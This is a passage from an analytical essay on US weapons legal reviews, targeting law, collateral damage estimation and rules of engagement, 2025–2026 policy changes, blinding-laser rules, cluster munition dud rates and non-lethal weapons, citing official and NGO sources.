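Most weapons are less clear-cut, and words like "calculated" and "necessarily" leave room for judgment. Two careful lawyers might disagree about the coated fragments if the coating also disabled soldiers a little faster. The legal opinion may then look more certain than the reasoning behind it, because a finding that a weapon is lawful need not show how close the question was. A risk matrix at least shows how likely the engineers think a mishap is.

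It is also unclear who settles a dispute. When the Stockholm institute asked whether the reviewer's decision was binding and whether anyone could appeal it, DoD replied to both questions that the attorney provides an opinion and that DoD policy is to comply with international law. The department's General Counsel gives guidance on significant issues in weapons reviews, which suggests that a serious disagreement would go to that office, but the reply does not describe an appeals process.

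Different events reopen the safety decision and the legal one. New accident reports can raise the estimate of a safety risk and require someone to accept the risk again. An Army legal opinion is no longer valid when soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, as McKee and Colclough explain for the Lieber Institute. The U.S. Air Force also requires a new review for any use that was not reasonably contemplated in the earlier review. Its lawyers monitor changes in international law and must notify the relevant offices if a change affects an earlier opinion.

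Poor performance generally has no legal effect. In DoD's view, a weapon that fails to fire or explodes at the wrong time is usually a practical problem, and commanders would stop using it for military reasons. There are exceptions, such as treaty standards for the self-destruction of mines delivered by aircraft or artillery. Lawand and colleagues give performance more weight and include it in the evidence for a review. Their approach seems better suited to deciding whether a weapon is indiscriminate, because a lawyer must know how accurate a weapon is to judge whether forces can direct it at a target.

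### Why the lawyer can only recommend conditions

If the plan for a laser omitted the precautions a treaty requires against accidental blindness, the lawyer would advise the program to add training or other practical measures, but generally would not have the authority to order them alone.

This follows from the lawyer's place in the organization. Lawyers support the acquisition process but do not direct it, and they do not command the units that will receive the weapon. Operating rules must also account for factors outside the review, such as the enemy, the terrain and the other weapons available. If a lawyer wrote operating rules for each new shell, those rules could conflict with the commander's orders or with the rules for similar shells.

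The limit matters less when a condition repeats the law. Commanders must follow the restriction on booby traps whether or not the lawyer recommends it, so the recommendation is only a reminder. But the chain of command may decline a sensible measure that the law does not require, such as extra training before crews fire near towns, without making the weapon unlawful. Advice written during procurement may also never reach the people who use the weapon years later.

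### Weaknesses of the system

The best-known criticism is that few states appear to conduct reviews. In 2006 Lawand and colleagues listed only nine known to do so: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. DoD still relied on that list in 2017. The list is now twenty years old and includes only procedures known to the ICRC, so the number today is probably higher. But most states have joined the protocol, and nine is a small fraction of that number.

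A state without a formal procedure may still ask its lawyers about new weapons. The United States did so for decades before it set up formal procedures in 1974, but this informal practice had limits. In hearings published that year, General Prugh, the legal adviser to the Secretary of the Army, told a House subcommittee that he could not say the chance to advise on a new development was "a frequent one," and that many developments never reached the lawyers at an early stage.

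Secrecy makes even the formal reviews hard to judge. DoD defends it by citing the confidentiality of legal advice, manufacturers' trade secrets and the classification of some designs. These reasons justify withholding many details, but they do not explain why DoD could not publish more of its legal conclusions. An Army journal already did this in 1988, when it printed the full legal memorandum on antipersonnel lasers. DoD has also published most of its procedures, so outsiders can check what questions a lawyer should ask, but they cannot check how well those questions were answered.

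The secrecy would matter less if someone independent conducted the review. Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful. DoD lawyers often ask colleagues in other services to concur, and each service still needs its own review before it acquires the same weapon. The lawyers may also consider other countries' views, although these do not bind them. Colleagues in another service can catch a weak argument, but they work for the same department and are likely to share its settled positions, as the 2013 review illustrates. An international reviewer would be more independent, but states would probably refuse to show it their most secret designs.

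McKee and Colclough raise a different concern, that the Army's central legal office could become a bottleneck when troops modify weapons within days. They suggest that legal advisers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or that a central board give priority to urgent cases. Reviews in the field would bring the lawyer closer to the people who know how the weapon works, but also to the commander who wants to use it, which could make an unfavorable opinion harder to give.

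The United States treats the review as good practice rather than a duty under customary law. Its Department of Defense argues that too few states conduct reviews to establish a custom. McKee and Colclough agree that Article 36 is not generally considered customary, but add that other commitments, such as the duty to respect the law of war and the ban on using unlawful weapons, may imply a responsibility to assess new weapons. Lawand and colleagues make a similar argument for all states, since a government can hardly avoid unlawful weapons without checking whether its weapons are lawful.

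The disagreement has limited effect while DoD policy requires reviews. But a department can change its own policy more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and DoD recently ended a program on civilian harm that it had also created itself. If DoD stopped reviewing weapons, the bans on superfluous injury and indiscriminate weapons would still bind the United States, but nobody would have to check whether a weapon complied with them before troops used it.

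## Misuse, targeting law and rules of engagement

A favorable legal opinion on a shell covers the ways its buyers plan or expect to use it. A gun crew could still deliberately fire a lawful shell at a village. Armed forces guard against that later by applying the law on attacks, issuing orders, and training, advising and, if necessary, punishing the people who use the weapon.

### Why the review leaves out misuse

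The review covers only a weapon's normal or expected use. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand et al., ICRC, 2006) quotes the ICRC commentary's explanation that "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited." If the possibility of misuse were enough to make a weapon unlawful, rifles would be unlawful and no army could arm itself.

Some weapons are unlawful in themselves. The commentary's examples are poison and any weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. If someone uses a precise weapon against civilians, that use is unlawful, but the weapon remains lawful.

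The U.S. Department of Defense made the same distinction in its 2017 answers, explaining that targeting questions, such as whether an attacker aims only at military objectives, generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful. The unit that uses the weapon has to settle those questions. A state has to keep a weapon that is unlawful in itself out of its arsenal, and no order can make its use acceptable. If someone uses a lawful weapon unlawfully, the state can keep the weapon, but the people responsible have to answer for what they did.

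In the ICRC guide, a weapon's legality depends on how forces are expected to use it on the battlefield, as well as on its design and intended purpose. On that reading, a reviewer cannot dismiss a common and predictable use as misuse just because the developer left it out of the plan. For example, a developer might describe a shell as a weapon for open country although everyone involved knows that the next war will be fought in towns. The US review concentrates on the intended concept of employment, which gives the developer's description more influence.

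Under the guide, reviewers should also pass on what they learn. If a weapon's destructive radius is so wide that forces could hardly use it lawfully in a town, the reviewer should attach conditions to the approval, and the armed forces should write them into the rules of engagement. US lawyers can usually only recommend such conditions, so lawful use depends more on the people who plan and order attacks.

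### What takes over when troops have the weapon

Targeting law applies to each attack and binds both the commander who orders it and the crew that fires. Neither can use the weapons review as an excuse. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2023) bases the rules of distinction and proportionality on the broader principles of military necessity, humanity and honor. These principles are so general that they leave a lot to judgment, which commanders often have to exercise quickly.

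Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available at all times to advise commanders on the law and on what troops should be taught about it. Troops also need technical training, because someone who shoots badly endangers bystanders even if they know the law well. The US Navy, for example, sets minimum standards for small arms training and qualification.

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander may also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit without orders, if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This gives a battery commander a personal reason to watch what the gun crews do. The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School's *Law of War Deskbook* (2010), which US Army lawyers study, covers the doctrine together with war crimes.

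A court-martial can convict soldiers who deliberately attack civilians, but only after the harm is done, and prosecutors often have to prove what the accused knew or intended. An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, so the threat of prison probably deters deliberate misuse better than it deters poor judgment.

### Why rules of engagement are often stricter than the law

Rules of engagement are orders, so a headquarters can change them within hours, but they cannot authorize an attack that the law forbids. Most of the reasons for them are political or military rather than legal. A president may want to keep a war from spreading, or an ally may object to strikes near its border. Commanders may also want to prevent units from firing on each other or to save scarce ammunition.

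Suppose a headquarters bans artillery fire within 300 meters of a house unless a general approves it. A battery commander checks a target, concludes that the danger to civilians is small, and fires without approval at a mortar team 200 meters from a house. The commander has complied with the law of war but disobeyed an order, and the army can punish the disobedience even though the attack was lawful. The headquarters could also relax the rule the next day without any change in the law, and civilians would lose the protection it gave them. Much of the protection civilians receive in practice may come from rules of this kind.

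### A planned strike on a barn

Suppose drones follow the mortar team from the orchard to a barn at the edge of a village. Soldiers carry ammunition crates in and out of the barn at night, and a family of six lives in a farmhouse 80 meters away. The commander has a day to plan an attack on the barn. The numbers below are illustrative.

**Distinction.** A barn is normally a civilian object, so the commander needs evidence that it has become a military objective. The 2016 edition of DoD's law of war manual denied that customary law presumed anyone or anything to be civilian. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) explains that DoD changed this position in July 2023. Under the 2023 edition, commanders must presume that people and objects are civilian and may attack only if the available information indicates a military objective.

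The commander must honestly believe, using professional judgment, that the barn is a military objective. The certainty required depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage of the attack. Drone video of the crates on two nights would probably be enough. A single tip from a villager probably would not, because the commander has a day to look again.

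Caroline Krass, then DoD's General Counsel, said in the department's announcement that the new edition made the rules that protect civilians clearer. Voss is less sure that it changed much. The evidence needed to attack seems to be the same under both editions, so any benefit would have to come from commanders thinking differently when they start by assuming that a barn is civilian.

**Precautions.** An attacker should look for ways to reduce civilian harm before weighing what remains, according to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*. One way is to choose a weapon with less blast when civilian buildings nearby are at particular risk. The commander's staff compares three plans, assuming that a hit on the farmhouse would kill two thirds of the people inside:

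| Plan | People in the farmhouse | Chance of hitting it | Deaths if hit | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided M795 shells at night | 6 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| Unguided M795 shells in mid-morning | 3 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| One guided shell in mid-morning | 3 | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |

If a guided shell is available and would destroy the ammunition just as reliably, the commander should use it and wait for morning. But the commander only has to take precautions that are feasible. The battery may have no guided shells, or the mortar team may be about to use the ammunition against a base that night. The commander might then lawfully choose the first plan, even though it is ten times as dangerous to the family.

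An expected 0.1 deaths in this case means a 5 percent chance of killing two people. The proportionality rule requires the commander to compare that with the concrete and direct military advantage of destroying the ammunition. If the store would supply a week of mortar fire, the attack would very likely be proportionate. One expected death is harder to judge, because it might be excessive for destroying a dozen mortar rounds but acceptable for destroying a brigade's main depot. Reasonable commanders could disagree about targets between those two.

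Just Security stresses that lawyers judge a decision to attack by what the commander expected beforehand. If a guided shell hits a farmhouse and kills two people, the attack was lawful provided the commander's estimate of civilian harm was reasonable. A commander who orders an attack expecting it to kill twenty civilians for a trivial military gain breaks the law, even if all of them turn out to be away.

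A commander's intention affects whether an attack is lawful, even when the expected deaths are the same. A commander who attacks the barn knowing that the family may die can act lawfully. Aiming at the farmhouse to frighten the villagers is a war crime, however small the chance of killing anyone and whatever the military benefit.

The rule of proportionality applies to one attack at a time. Twenty strikes like the one with the guided shell would kill two people on average, and the rule does not require anyone to decide whether that total is acceptable. A headquarters can set a limit for a whole campaign as a matter of policy.

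The status of the victims can also affect the calculation. Suppose the enemy pays two villagers to load crates inside the barn. Under the DoD manual, a commander deciding whether their deaths would be excessive may consider that the enemy was responsible for putting them there. Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Sara Jacobs raised this passage in a letter to Krass. Voss agrees that its wording is ambiguous enough for commanders to discount such civilians, and the 2023 update did not change it.

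### How US forces estimate civilian harm

US forces have a standard method for estimating the civilian harm from an attack. The main public account is *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that was not written for public release. Later guidance may have changed some details.

The method has five levels. A trained analyst first draws a zone around the target where the weapon could endanger civilians. If the zone contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the analyst reports a low estimate and stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where the analysis of the weapon and surroundings is more detailed and the restrictions on the attack are usually tighter. For example, the crew may have to use a particular fuze setting, or the pilot may have to approach from a direction that sends fragments away from houses.

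A strike with a low estimate can still endanger civilians. At the first three levels, the zone ends where a person standing unprotected in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds, so someone just outside it could face a risk close to 10 percent. At the fourth level, the limit is 1 percent blast damage to civilian buildings, because analysts assume that people will be indoors and that collapsing walls and debris will be the main danger.

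At the fifth level the analyst estimates casualties, using tables of how many people are likely to be in each kind of building by day and by night. The analyst then compares this estimate with a casualty cutoff value, which the president, the defense secretary or a senior commander sets for the operation. If the cutoff is zero and the estimate for the barn is one death, the strike has to go through a special process for sensitive targets.

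The civilian casualty cutoff is a policy limit and does not replace the rule of proportionality. Even with a cutoff of five, one death might be excessive for a minor target, and ten might be proportionate for a major one. The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, objected that without a cutoff nothing forces officials to discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon responded that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates its method. This partly missed her objection, since a better estimate of deaths does not determine how many a commander may accept.

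The danger the M795 poses to the family depends heavily on where they are assumed to be. Artillery shells have no fuze that would bury them completely before they explode, so at the fourth level the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly recommend a fuze that sets them off in the air. An airburst reduces the danger to buildings and the people inside, but it spreads fragments over open ground. In the mid-morning plan, three members of the family are out of the house, and the airburst would put them in more danger if they are working in a field beside the barn.

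### What the estimate leaves out

The 2015 instruction excludes several causes of harm from the estimate, and weapon malfunction is one of them. Analysts must assume that weapons "will function as designed," including their guidance systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) contains the same exclusion. The most important gaps are easy to picture at the barn:

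| Excluded from the estimate | What might happen at the barn |
|---|---|
| Weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and changes of tactics by the operator | A faulty propellant charge drops a shell short, into the village |
| Passing civilians whose presence nobody could reasonably predict | A cyclist rides past as the shell lands |
| The single shells that an observer uses to correct the aim | The first shell lands beside the farmhouse |
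| Secondary explosions | The ammunition in the barn explodes and destroys the farmhouse |

For this target, the last gap, secondary explosions, may be the largest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that nobody can consistently measure or predict these explosions, and they tell commanders to stay aware of the added risk. This is honest, but it gives commanders no number for a danger that could exceed all the harm counted in the estimate. The 2009 edition does not list secondary explosions as an exclusion.

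The gap for malfunctions is narrower than it first appears, because the danger zone includes each weapon's known inaccuracy, but it does not cover defective shells. If one shell in a thousand falls far short, a barrage of 36 has about a 3.5 percent chance of at least one such failure, not much below the 5 percent chance that the guided shell hits the farmhouse.

Safety engineers may have assessed that failure years earlier, but for the shell in general, without knowing about this village. The analyst knows about the village but assumes that the shell will work. Unless someone combines the two assessments, the commander decides without an estimate of the chance that a malfunction kills a civilian in this attack.

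The instruction also exempts tank guns, machine guns and rockets fired from helicopters from the formal estimate, because their danger comes more from where the rounds scatter than from how they explode. The law still applies to these weapons. The method doesn't cover live-fire training because it allows more risk than is acceptable there, so the same shell is subject to stricter safety rules on a practice range than in combat near a foreign village.

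Under the instruction, other factors such as the mission and the risk to friendly forces may outweigh even a complete estimate, and nobody should use the method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. The method also does not limit the right of self-defense. The 2009 edition warns that it is "not an exact science." These caveats are reasonable for a planning tool, but they make civilian protection depend heavily on the officer who reads the result.

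### The users this system assumes

A military can leave misuse out of the weapons review because it knows a great deal about the people who will use the weapon. The soldiers in a gun crew are on a roster, have trained on the gun, take orders from a named officer, and can be tried by court-martial. The same is true of the staff who plan the attack. Analysts who estimate civilian harm must qualify and be certified, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff require a registry of those who have.

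The reviewing lawyer did not have to consider a person who steals an M795 shell and buries it as a roadside bomb. Nobody has trained the thief or can give the thief orders, and the police may never learn who it was. Armed forces rely mostly on guards and locked magazines to stop such people, but these do not help a company whose AI model is open to the public.

The assumption can also fail inside an army. Voss writes that some people fear the good-faith standard in the 2023 manual will leave commanders too afraid of getting it wrong to act, while others fear commanders will exploit its vagueness because no court can really enforce it. Voss expects most commanders to act reasonably, and thinks the new presumption would change nothing in an army whose commanders do not. If that is right, the written rule matters less than the lawyers, supervisors and investigators around the commander.

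### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has changed much of that support. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force, the two services' top lawyers. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks." Critics objected that lawyers who fear dismissal may hesitate to tell a commander that an attack is unlawful.

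The removals left the law unchanged. Legal advice to commanders is confidential, so it is hard to establish whether lawyers now give weaker advice. Although commanders can ignore a legal adviser's warning, the objection is still serious because they cannot benefit from a warning the adviser never gives.

The administration has also assigned military lawyers, often called JAGs, to other work. About 600 have served as immigration judges or special assistant US attorneys, according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). Two weeks earlier, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) had put the number only in the dozens. Republican lawmakers dropped a proposed limit on these assignments. A later proposal from members of both parties would have Congress's auditors study the effect on readiness and morale,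 according to *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026). Such a study could help, because the totals do not show how many of these lawyers would otherwise have advised on attacks.

Rules on the use of force have loosened too. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had lowered the rank needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of targets. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, Hegseth condemned "stupid rules of engagement" and promised troops more freedom to fight. His argument has some merit, because slow approval can let a mortar team escape and kill soldiers the next day. But if a more junior officer can now approve the strike on the barn, fewer people have a chance to notice that the farmhouse is occupied.

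A government may relax its own rules as far as the law allows, so such a change is not necessarily illegal. Defense analysts told Allam that the overall approach was more aggression with less accountability. The personnel also pointed to the firing of inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments. Those firings are directly relevant to whether people who misuse a weapon will face consequences.

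Allam reports that the civilian harm program, which Hegseth ended against the advice of senior officers, had called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time before an attack. The commander at the barn would need that information to choose between night and morning. The Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work, according to Turse, but faster assessments are useful only if the records they rely on are good.

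The United States has also withdrawn from some of the international work. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in war, although the United States had helped found the group of countries that met. Critics see these decisions as part of a wider problem. Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026) argue in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* that Hegseth's efforts to remake the armed forces along ideological lines threaten national security.

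The casualty figures do not show how much harm the changes have done, because they cannot be compared with the number of people who would have died under the old policies. This is true both of Rose and Allam's count of deaths since the cuts and of the Pentagon's acknowledgment that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, reported in CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon's total also leaves out any deaths from its airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Critics dispute that the people on those boats were lawful targets, and if the critics are right, the official count omits civilians whom US forces killed on purpose.

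## Lasers, unexploded submunitions and non-lethal weapons

Accidents with an artillery shell are easy to distinguish from the harm it is meant to cause, because a fire in a magazine is very different from a fragment hitting an enemy soldier. The distinction is less clear for some other weapons. A laser injures a friendly soldier's eye in the same way it injures an enemy's. A cluster submunition that fails to explode can kill a farmer years later. A non-lethal weapon is meant to hurt people, but only to a limited degree.

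### The same eye injury under different rules

Troops use lasers to measure distances, mark targets for guided bombs and dazzle drivers who don't stop at a checkpoint. The lens of the eye focuses the beam onto a small spot on the retina. According to the Federation of American Scientists, looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail. A stronger beam can cause bleeding inside the eye and permanent vision loss.

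Engineers can calculate the distance within which a laser beam is dangerous. Suppose a green laser emits a quarter of a watt in a beam that widens by five centimeters every 100 meters. A common safety limit for a brief glimpse of visible light is 2.5 milliwatts per square centimeter. The beam weakens to that level roughly 225 meters away, where it covers 100 square centimeters, a circle about 11 centimeters across. Anyone on either side who looks into the beam from closer than that risks an injury.

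The danger a laser poses to friendly troops is an ordinary safety problem. A 2011 Department of Defense (DoD) instruction covers safety reviews of laser systems as well as other weapons. The DoD's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) explains how the reviews work for a weapon that two or more services will use. The services' safety boards examine the weapon together, and the Air Force has a separate board for directed-energy weapons, which include lasers. The program submits its safety data at least 45 days before the meeting. The boards must then agree on one set of findings before troops receive the weapon. As with a shell, acquisition officials accept the remaining risk.

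The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is the main rule protecting an enemy's eyes. Article 1 bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of several combat functions. The ban protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training their forces, to avoid causing permanent blindness with other laser systems. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use of lasers, for instance against optical equipment.

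The protocol also defines permanent blindness as a loss of sight that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling, with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people see at 200 feet. A soldier who loses the sight of one eye would therefore not usually count as permanently blind under the protocol, although a safety engineer would record the injury as serious.

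| Who loses their sight | How it happens | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly soldier | Walks into the beam of a rangefinder during training | Safety review; an official accepts the remaining risk |
| An enemy soldier | Faces a laser built to blind people permanently | Article 1 bans the weapon |
| An enemy gunner | Looks through a tank sight that a laser is meant to disable | Article 3 excludes this from the ban, but Article 2 requires precautions |
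| A driver at a checkpoint | Receives a dazzling beam from too close | Article 2 in an armed conflict; the weapon's own safety limits |

The designer's purpose determines whether a laser weapon is banned, but the duty to take precautions applies to unintended blindness, which is therefore a legal matter as well as a safety matter. Training is one of the few measures named in the protocol, although it ranks near the bottom of the safety standard's list.

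Article 1 does not clearly cover a soldier who deliberately blinds someone with a rangefinder, because rangefinders are not designed to blind people. The soldier's conduct would still be very hard to reconcile with the duty to avoid permanent blindness.

A reviewing lawyer cannot rely only on the developer's stated purpose. If a supposed dazzler were far more powerful than dazzling requires, its power would be evidence that the developer designed it to blind. The engineers' calculation of a safe distance can therefore help answer the legal question. Burgei and Foley (2019) report that the dazzling lasers US forces use have gone through legal review for compliance with treaties and the law of war, and that many years of eye-safety research have shaped their design and the accompanying training.

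The United States initially opposed the ban. In January 1995 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, argued that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later, negotiators adopted a text that still allowed lasers aimed at optical equipment, and the United States eventually joined the protocol. The physics of the injury had not changed, so no one could have predicted the ban from a safety analysis.

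### Why submunitions fail to explode

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions over an area, so one weapon can hit many targets. Submunitions that land without exploding, called duds, can go off when someone picks them up or hits them with a plow.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines the M85, an Israeli-made submunition that many governments regarded as the most reliable of its kind. Submunitions of this type typically weigh about 300 grams and measure about 40 millimeters across. A shaped charge pierces armor while the casing breaks into fragments. The M85 studied has an impact fuze and a backup self-destruct mechanism.

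The spin of the shell helps to arm the M85 submunition, but the spin rate depends on how much propellant the crew uses. More of the submunitions fail at high spin rates. Others are damaged when the shell ejects them or when they collide with each other in the air. If a collision tears off the ribbon that stabilizes the submunition and helps arm it, a safety slide may stay in place. Neither the fuze nor its backup, the self-destruct mechanism, can then work.

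A farmer's death from an unexploded submunition looks like a mishap under the definitions in the US safety standard, but submunitions' failures to explode are more predictable than most accidents.

### One strike at two failure rates

Human Rights Watch reports that a typical volley of six US M26 rockets releases 3,864 submunitions over an area with a one-kilometer radius, and that the submunitions had a failure rate of 5 to 23 percent in tests. The table compares the 23 percent rate with the 1 percent standard the Pentagon later adopted, assuming that the duds spread evenly.

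| | 1 percent fail | 23 percent fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duds from one volley | 39 | 889 |
| Duds per square kilometer | 12 | 283 |
| Duds in a ten-hectare field | 1.2 | 28 |

Even at a 1 percent dud rate, a volley is practically certain to leave some duds. The commander does not want them, but can expect about 39 as confidently as the explosions on the target. The harm they are likely to do to civilians is therefore legally foreseen and belongs in the judgment on proportionality. The US method for estimating civilian harm may not account for this harm, because analysts must assume that weapons function as designed and, if they applied that assumption literally, would count none of the duds.

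Ordinary shells fail too, but a battery that fired 36 M795 shells with a 1 percent failure rate would expect fewer than one dud. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and other explosives, makes the same point in a notice for the 2025 re-release of its *M85* (2007) by comparing two versions of a missile. If 10 percent of the warheads or submunitions failed, 500 missiles with single warheads would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500.

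### Claimed rates and rates in the field

People who clear duds usually find far more of them than manufacturers and officials predict. The figures below come from the study of the M85, the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), Atlas News' *Ukraine Receives Cluster Munitions From U.S* (2023) and Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*.

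| Submunitions | Claimed failure rate | Rate reported by people who clear them |
|---|---|---|
| M85 with self-destruct | Under 1 percent | 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent at three sites in Lebanon |
| Types in US stockpiles | 2 to 5 percent, from some manufacturers | Often 10 to 30 percent |
| US artillery submunitions of the kind sent to Ukraine in 2023 | 2.35 percent, from US officials | At least 20 percent, as an estimate |

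The M85 figures are the strongest evidence, because King and colleagues surveyed the strike sites in detail and left out containers that had failed to open properly. Only the three sites had enough data for a firm conclusion. At the others, the researchers could say only that the rate was well above 1 percent. The estimate for the shells sent to Ukraine is weaker, since it is based on experience clearing similar submunitions elsewhere.

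A larger test would not necessarily close the gap. If testers fire 300 submunitions and all of them explode, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but only under test conditions. Testers usually fire onto hard ground, where impact fuzes work well and the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. In a war, crews may fire old submunitions into mud or trees. King and colleagues conclude that nobody could reliably check whether a weapon met a legal limit of 1 percent.

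The result also depends on which duds the testers count. Some governments have used a "dangerous dud rate," which includes only duds with an armed fuze. Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading* gives the example of 5,000 submunitions that leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7 percent, but the dangerous dud rate is 0.7 percent.

Norwegian Army researchers expected to prove that unarmed duds were harmless. They put some in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, and about 24 percent exploded, destroying 32 mixers. A government that met its limit by not counting unarmed duds would therefore ignore many that could still kill.

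### How the failure rate became a legal question

DoD usually treats a weapon's failure to explode as a practical problem, but for submunitions, US policy makers gradually made the failure rate a condition for buying, selling and using them.

Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* notes that in January 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen required a failure rate below 1 percent for new submunitions that reached a production decision from fiscal year 2005. In June 2008, a later defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 US forces use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, a combatant commander, one of the most senior operational commanders, had to approve the use of any that did not meet that standard.

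The Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) presented the 1 percent rule as a safety standard against "unintended consequences." However, the rule was more like a legal ban in one respect, because no official could waive it after 2018.

The department's plan for enforcing the rule had a weakness, because it left the checking to the organizations that wanted the weapons. Each service would verify its own failure rates, according to the State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a cable with guidance for US embassies. The services also had to check the rate after actual use and act if it was too high, which was a sensible requirement given the findings from Lebanon.

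DoD reversed the rule in November 2017, a year before it would have taken full effect. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan's memo cited new threats and years of underspending on replacements. He also argued that the military needed the existing stock to prepare for a possible war with North Korea. In extreme situations, combatant commanders may now accept the risk and approve cluster munitions with dud rates above 1 percent. DoD will keep the old stock until enough better weapons are available, with no deadline. New purchases must meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) adds that the memo left combatant commanders responsible for complying with the law of war.

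The 2017 policy was still the latest in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition." If DoD's reviewing lawyers agreed with him, they would have to find every cluster munition unlawful. But his public remark is not a legal opinion, and DoD has been buying more of these weapons.

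Basmaci and Chappell report in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that in September 2025 the US Army signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with an Israeli state-owned company for a new artillery shell, the XM1208. The Army has also looked for US manufacturers able to make 30,000 a year. Each XM1208 carries nine submunitions, while one of the shells that carry the M85 submunition holds 49, so at the same failure rate the XM1208 would leave less than a fifth as many duds. But if crews fired a year's output of 30,000 shells and 1 percent of the submunitions failed, 2,700 duds would remain.

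Since fiscal year 2008, Congress has generally barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent. The buyer must also agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, away from civilians. The current wording applies the limit to submunitions "after arming," which might allow an exporter to exclude duds that never armed from the failure rate. A president can override the limit in exceptional circumstances, and Basmaci and Chappell count at least seven waivers by President Biden for transfers to Ukraine.

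### The treaty that rejected a reliability test

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. Governments agreed on it in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exempt submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below 1 percent. The evidence from Lebanon informed the talks, and the final text contains neither exemption.

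The convention exempts a few weapons that meet all of several design conditions. They must carry fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, and have electronic systems that destroy or disable it if it fails. An inspector can check most of these conditions by examining the weapon, without waiting to see how many duds it leaves. The State Department's cable cites the German SMArt 155 shell as a weapon that the United States classes as a cluster munition but the convention does not. The XM1208 carries fewer than ten submunitions, but that alone would not exempt it.

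The United States has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. US officials argue that cluster munitions let a smaller force stop a larger one, and that armies without them would fire longer barrages of ordinary shells and destroy more buildings. This is a serious argument about the moment of attack, especially in open country, but it is weaker for the years afterward, because an ordinary barrage leaves far fewer duds and a child can pick up a submunition more easily than a heavy shell. Norwegian People's Aid also argues that guided shells and other newer weapons can do the same job.

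Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) gives the convention 124 members, while Basmaci and Chappell count 111 countries that have ratified it. The higher number probably includes states that have only signed. Lithuania withdrew in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions must give up these weapons even if every dud is an accident. The United States deals with duds mainly through policy, export law and the commander's judgment on proportionality. Both approaches treat the harm as unintended, but they differ in how much predictable failure they accept for the sake of the weapon's military value.

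### Measuring how much a non-lethal weapon hurts

Non-lethal weapons include dazzling lasers, sponge-tipped rounds, flashbang grenades and beams that heat the skin. DoD develops them to stop or move people with as little risk of death or lasting injury as possible, but its policy does not require that risk to be zero.

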